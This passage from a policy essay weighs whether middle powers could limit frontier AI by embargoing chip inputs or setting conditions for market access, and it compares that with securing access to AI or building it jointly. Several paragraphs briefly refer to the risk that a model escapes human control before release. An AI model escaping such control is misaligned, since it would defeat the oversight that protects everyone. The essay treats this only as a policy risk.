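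The coalition would do much more to limit growth. If American computing power would otherwise double every nine months, the recent growth rate of AI chip sales, it would reach about 6.3 times its starting level after two years. Under a complete ban it would stay level or fall slightly, leaving American developers with about a sixth of the chips they had expected.

Better algorithms would make up for some of the loss. At the pace Egan cites, the same chips could do eight times as much after two years. The combined gain would be about fifty-fold with free access to new chips, but eightfold without any, or less if a shortage of chips for experiments slowed research. A complete ban would therefore cause a long delay but would not hold American AI at its present level.

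This assumes that the ban would come as a surprise. Under the proposal, the coalition would publish its red lines and penalties beforehand, which helps deterrence but gives the target time to prepare. Italy stockpiled oil while the League of Nations spent months debating an oil embargo. American companies could similarly order extra memory as soon as a coalition threatening a ban began to form.

### How Washington could answer

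Brookings expects the United States to react with hostility even to a group of middle powers that only wants to build more AI of its own. Washington could attach conditions to licences for advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use its security relationships to discourage members, or impose tariffs on semiconductors under Section 232, a trade law that covers threats to national security. A coalition that withheld memory or lithography machines should expect all of these measures, along with secondary sanctions like those that drove European companies out of Iran.

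The coalition could also lose services that its governments use every day. Washington interrupted foreign access to two leading models in June 2026. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes how the American company Planet Labs withheld satellite images of the conflict with Iran at the White House's request. It also describes how Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection near Crimea in 2022 because SpaceX had not activated its Starlink service there. Military planners who rely on such companies would probably advise their governments to stay out of the coalition.

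The closest evidence on a middle power's bargaining strength is the negotiation over Dutch lithography sales to China between 2022 and 2024. Dylan interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials about it for *Challenges to Chokepoints*. He expected ASML to be the company most likely to give its government influence over Washington. The officials recognised ASML's importance, but none of the Americans mentioned Dutch retaliation as a reason for delaying the foreign direct product rule, which one of them called a "pistol on the table". They held back chiefly because President Biden wanted good relations with allies.

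These officials may exaggerate how freely they chose to be patient. The Dutch were also bargaining over sales to China and did not threaten to cut off American customers, so the case cannot show what would happen if they did. It does show that nobody in Washington took the possibility seriously.

Dylan gives a good reason for this. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the EUV light source in San Diego, ASML has other important operations in Connecticut and San Jose, and it manufactures the machines under an American government licence. If the Netherlands stopped deliveries, Washington could stop production. Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only if the leading state cannot replace its input, would lose more than the middle power from a break, and could not win by escalating the dispute. The Netherlands meets the first condition and probably fails the other two. South Korea meets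 the first for a few years, but a break would take away its largest market for advanced memory, and American troops help defend it against North Korea.

Washington might even take over the chokepoint. The essay *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* mentions a scenario by European researchers in which the Pentagon compares losing control of ASML's machines to the spread of nuclear weapons, and Washington then tries to impose joint governance on the company. The scenario is imagined, but it would be much more likely if a coalition had just used ASML against the United States.

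Under the proposal, members would respond to retaliation together, which would help with costs they can share. If American tariffs cost the Netherlands 2 per cent of its GDP, or about $26 billion a year, the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada could compensate it for less than 0.1 per cent of their combined GDP. But they could not replace the American security guarantee to South Korea, or defend Taiwan if the United States refused to.

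Washington could also punish members unequally, even if they act together. It could exempt the first member to leave, or offer it better access to AI than its partners had. The drafters have conceded that the first version of their proposal does not address such separate deals, and have suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. Governments that were themselves under American pressure would have to impose those penalties. The drafters also argue that leaders who truly feared superintelligence would be hard to bribe. That is a fair point, but elections could replace those leaders within a year or two.

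Forethought, a research organisation, would use the same inputs in the opposite way. It expects superintelligence to come from American companies and to make the United States overwhelmingly rich and powerful. It advises countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to help the United States beat China, and to use the American need for their help to bargain for a share of the results. Governments would need much less courage for this than for an embargo, but it would also speed up the project that the middle-power treaty is meant to stop.

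### Conditions for selling AI

Middle powers can exert milder pressure through their right to decide which AI products companies may sell to their citizens. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power partly as a state that has no leading developer to regulate while a model is being made, but whose market or influence gives it a say in how companies deploy the model and what they must demonstrate beforehand.

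The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It may argue to the Commission that its model does not belong in the category. Unlike a cap, the act does not forbid training above the threshold.

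The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale or order the developer to withdraw it. These powers over general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Developers of models already on sale by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The enforcement record is therefore too short to show how the Commission would treat a large American company that refused to comply.

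Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion and earns €4 billion of it in the EU. The largest possible fine would be €600 million, which it might pay if complying were expensive enough. Leaving the EU market would cost it the full €4 billion in sales. The threat of exclusion is much stronger than the fine, but it still has a limit. A company that earns a fifth of its profits in Europe will accept safety tests that cost 1 per cent of its total profits, but not a cap on training that would cost it half of them.

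A larger group of countries could demand more from developers. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to set joint conditions for entry to their markets. Developers would have to submit models to pre-release testing and independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities, fund safety research together and report incidents through a common system. LaForge and Orr want them to agree on red lines for AI development in time for a June 2027 summit in Geneva.

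The EU and the other countries that LaForge and Orr name have about 29 per cent of both world GDP and world population, so they would meet both thresholds of the superintelligence treaty. But LaForge and Orr would ask much less of them. These countries would not need to control a chokepoint, because a large number of paying customers is enough, and a member without chip factories could contribute as much as one with them.

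Joint conditions also address one of the developers' complaints. Il Foglio's *Le medie potenze possono salvare la governance dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), an opinion article in an Italian newspaper, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both said at Davos in January 2026 that they would prefer a slower pace. Neither thought he could slow down alone. If every company selling in a third of the world economy had to pass the same tests, none would fall behind competitors there by taking the time to pass them.

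An American company could still train a more dangerous model and keep it out of those markets. It could sell the model in the United States, supply it to the American government, or use it privately to speed up its own research. Conditions on market access cover only products sold there, while the main fear about superintelligence is that a model could escape control before anyone sells it. Foreign regulators could require evidence about every model the company trains, but they would need inspectors inside American laboratories to verify it.

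In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht says safety campaigners should stop trying to influence AI development from outside and instead help make the use of AI go well in middle powers, where he thinks they could achieve more. He accepts that rules on market entry can affect development, since companies cannot easily build a separate product for each market. This gives LaForge and Orr a reasonable case for testing and audits, but little support for a training cap.

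Enforcement would hurt members too. If they excluded a leading model, their companies and hospitals would have to use a worse one while American competitors still used it. Governments that complained when Washington cut off two models in June might find it hard to impose a similar loss on their own citizens a year later.

### What governments have been willing to sign

In February 2026, states met in A Coruña, Spain, to discuss the military use of AI. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did. Horowitz and Kahn note in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that about sixty countries had endorsed each of the two earlier documents, in 2023 and 2024. The documents are not enforceable and mostly contain commitments such as following the laws of war when using AI.

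Horowitz and Kahn blame much of the fall on uncertainty about relations with Washington. Governments that are unsure of their relations with the great powers find it difficult to sign statements those powers may oppose. If so many hesitated over a voluntary statement, few are likely to sign a treaty that requires them to embargo the United States. But middle powers led the process from the start. The Netherlands began it and South Korea hosted the second summit, so two countries that supply important chip inputs have some practice in organising others.

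A more encouraging sign came in October, when 20 countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, called for measures to control the most advanced AI models, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). The signatories included Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Together with the EU and Norway, those four have about 23 per cent of world GDP, enough to meet the treaty's first threshold, but less than 7 per cent of world population. Britain did not sign, although its prime minister, Andy Burnham, had promised at the United Nations to lead work towards a global agreement. Chatham House describes the statement as only a call to action, which is far easier for a government to sign than controls are to impose.

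Meanwhile, many of the same governments are trying to get more computing power. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, describes control over AI within a country's own borders as a widely shared priority. The EU has invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", very large AI computing centres, with up to €10 billion of public money. South Korea is paying several groups of companies to develop national models. A low cap on training would make much of this spending pointless.

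South Korea is especially important because of its memory chips. Draudt-Véjares and Lee (2026), in *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants*, find that Seoul has aligned itself with the United States to build its own industrial and political leverage. A government following that strategy has good reason to remind Washington how much it needs Korean memory chips, but very little reason to withhold them.

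Washington is also trying to keep such countries inside Pax Silica, which the EU had joined by September 2026, bringing it to 24 signatories. Brookings describes a draft letter, reported by Reuters in August, in which the State Department would tell partners they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a rival organisation founded by China, but the wording could also cover a compute treaty among middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent.

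American officials have dismissed the wider idea of a middle-power bloc. The German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* quotes Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, as saying that these countries have no coherent basis for alignment. Colby has an obvious interest in persuading them of that. But Gideon Rachman, a British columnist without that interest, argued in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations were already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI would make this worse.

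### The case for access or joint building

Most analysts of middle powers advise them to secure access to advanced AI or to build it together. Their argument is strongest if a coalition to limit compute cannot stop the United States. Its members will then have angered their protector, lost access to American models and given up their own development, and superintelligence will arrive anyway. Access or a joint project would at least give them something to use and to bargain with.

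*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, 2026) bases this advice on uncertainty about how fast AI will improve and how far the best systems will stay ahead of cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the US government will have the means and the motive to ration its best models. If the gap is small, a country can do well by adopting cheaper models quickly.

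A position in the supply chain helps middle powers in nearly all of these futures, especially those where AI most threatens their standing. The United States may be reluctant to cut off a country that supplies something it needs. This is compatible with Dylan's findings, because a supplier may be too vulnerable to start a dispute but valuable enough that the other side would rather avoid one. Chatham House likewise recommends specialising in one part of the supply chain, with ASML as its example.

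Brookings recommends that middle powers concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and other essential services, where customers care about who controls a system as well as how well it performs. Europe, Japan and South Korea already have the machinery and the industrial data. Governments could also pay for much of the effort with money they already spend. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, 200 times the public funding available for the gigafactories. If they committed part of that in advance, companies could borrow against the orders. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had binding orders and one company responsible for building the aircraft, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and never produced a serious rival to the American companies.

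Abecassis and colleagues make a more ambitious proposal, that middle powers develop leading general-purpose models in a single partnership. Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so countries that share the cost can afford models that none could afford alone. They project that in 2028 the most expensive training run will cost about $6.6 billion and the largest cluster about $20.6 billion. Members would guarantee one another access, and a group with its own advanced models would have more influence over international rules. A country that imports American models could suddenly lose access to them, while countries that each back a national champion duplicate one another's costs and still fall behind.

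They think the talent exists, since 87 of the 100 most cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This figure includes people born in those countries who now work in California, so it measures how many researchers a partnership might attract rather than how many it has. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* similarly argues that India, France and Japan should pool their resources. It adds that a group with its own systems could credibly threaten to switch away from American suppliers.

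The blueprint may cost much more than projected. Abecassis and colleagues warn that their figures are unreliable, and they cite Amodei's expectation that training runs would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, compared with their own projection of $1.1 billion. Brookings reports that five American companies were expected to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, and it thinks even its own narrower plan would need several hundred billion dollars over several years. The blueprint also depended on European gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, but the first are now unlikely to open before about the middle of 2028.

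A joint project might not make AI safer. Abecassis and colleagues hope that a partnership committed to responsible development would attract the best researchers and push other developers to behave better. But it would also be another organisation training very powerful models. In the earlier example of five risky developers, a sixth would raise the chance of a disaster from 9.6 to 11.4 per cent unless it made the others more careful.

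The choice depends largely on how likely a government thinks developers are to lose control of superintelligence, and on whether a coalition could prevent that. Suppose a government puts the risk at 10 per cent and the coalition's chance of preventing it at 5 per cent. Joining would then reduce the risk by half a percentage point, which is worth a great deal of lost trade if losing control would mean human extinction. A government that thinks the coalition would collapse at the first American threat would expect only the lost trade. Access and joint building offer benefits in the other 90 per cent of cases, but none if developers lose control, because a share in the project would not protect a country.

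Governments that build computing capacity now would find it harder to impose limits later. According to the blueprint's notes, its partnership would run on American chips. Japan's new cluster would too. The more of these chips the members installed, the more the United States could take away if they later withheld memory or lithography machines.
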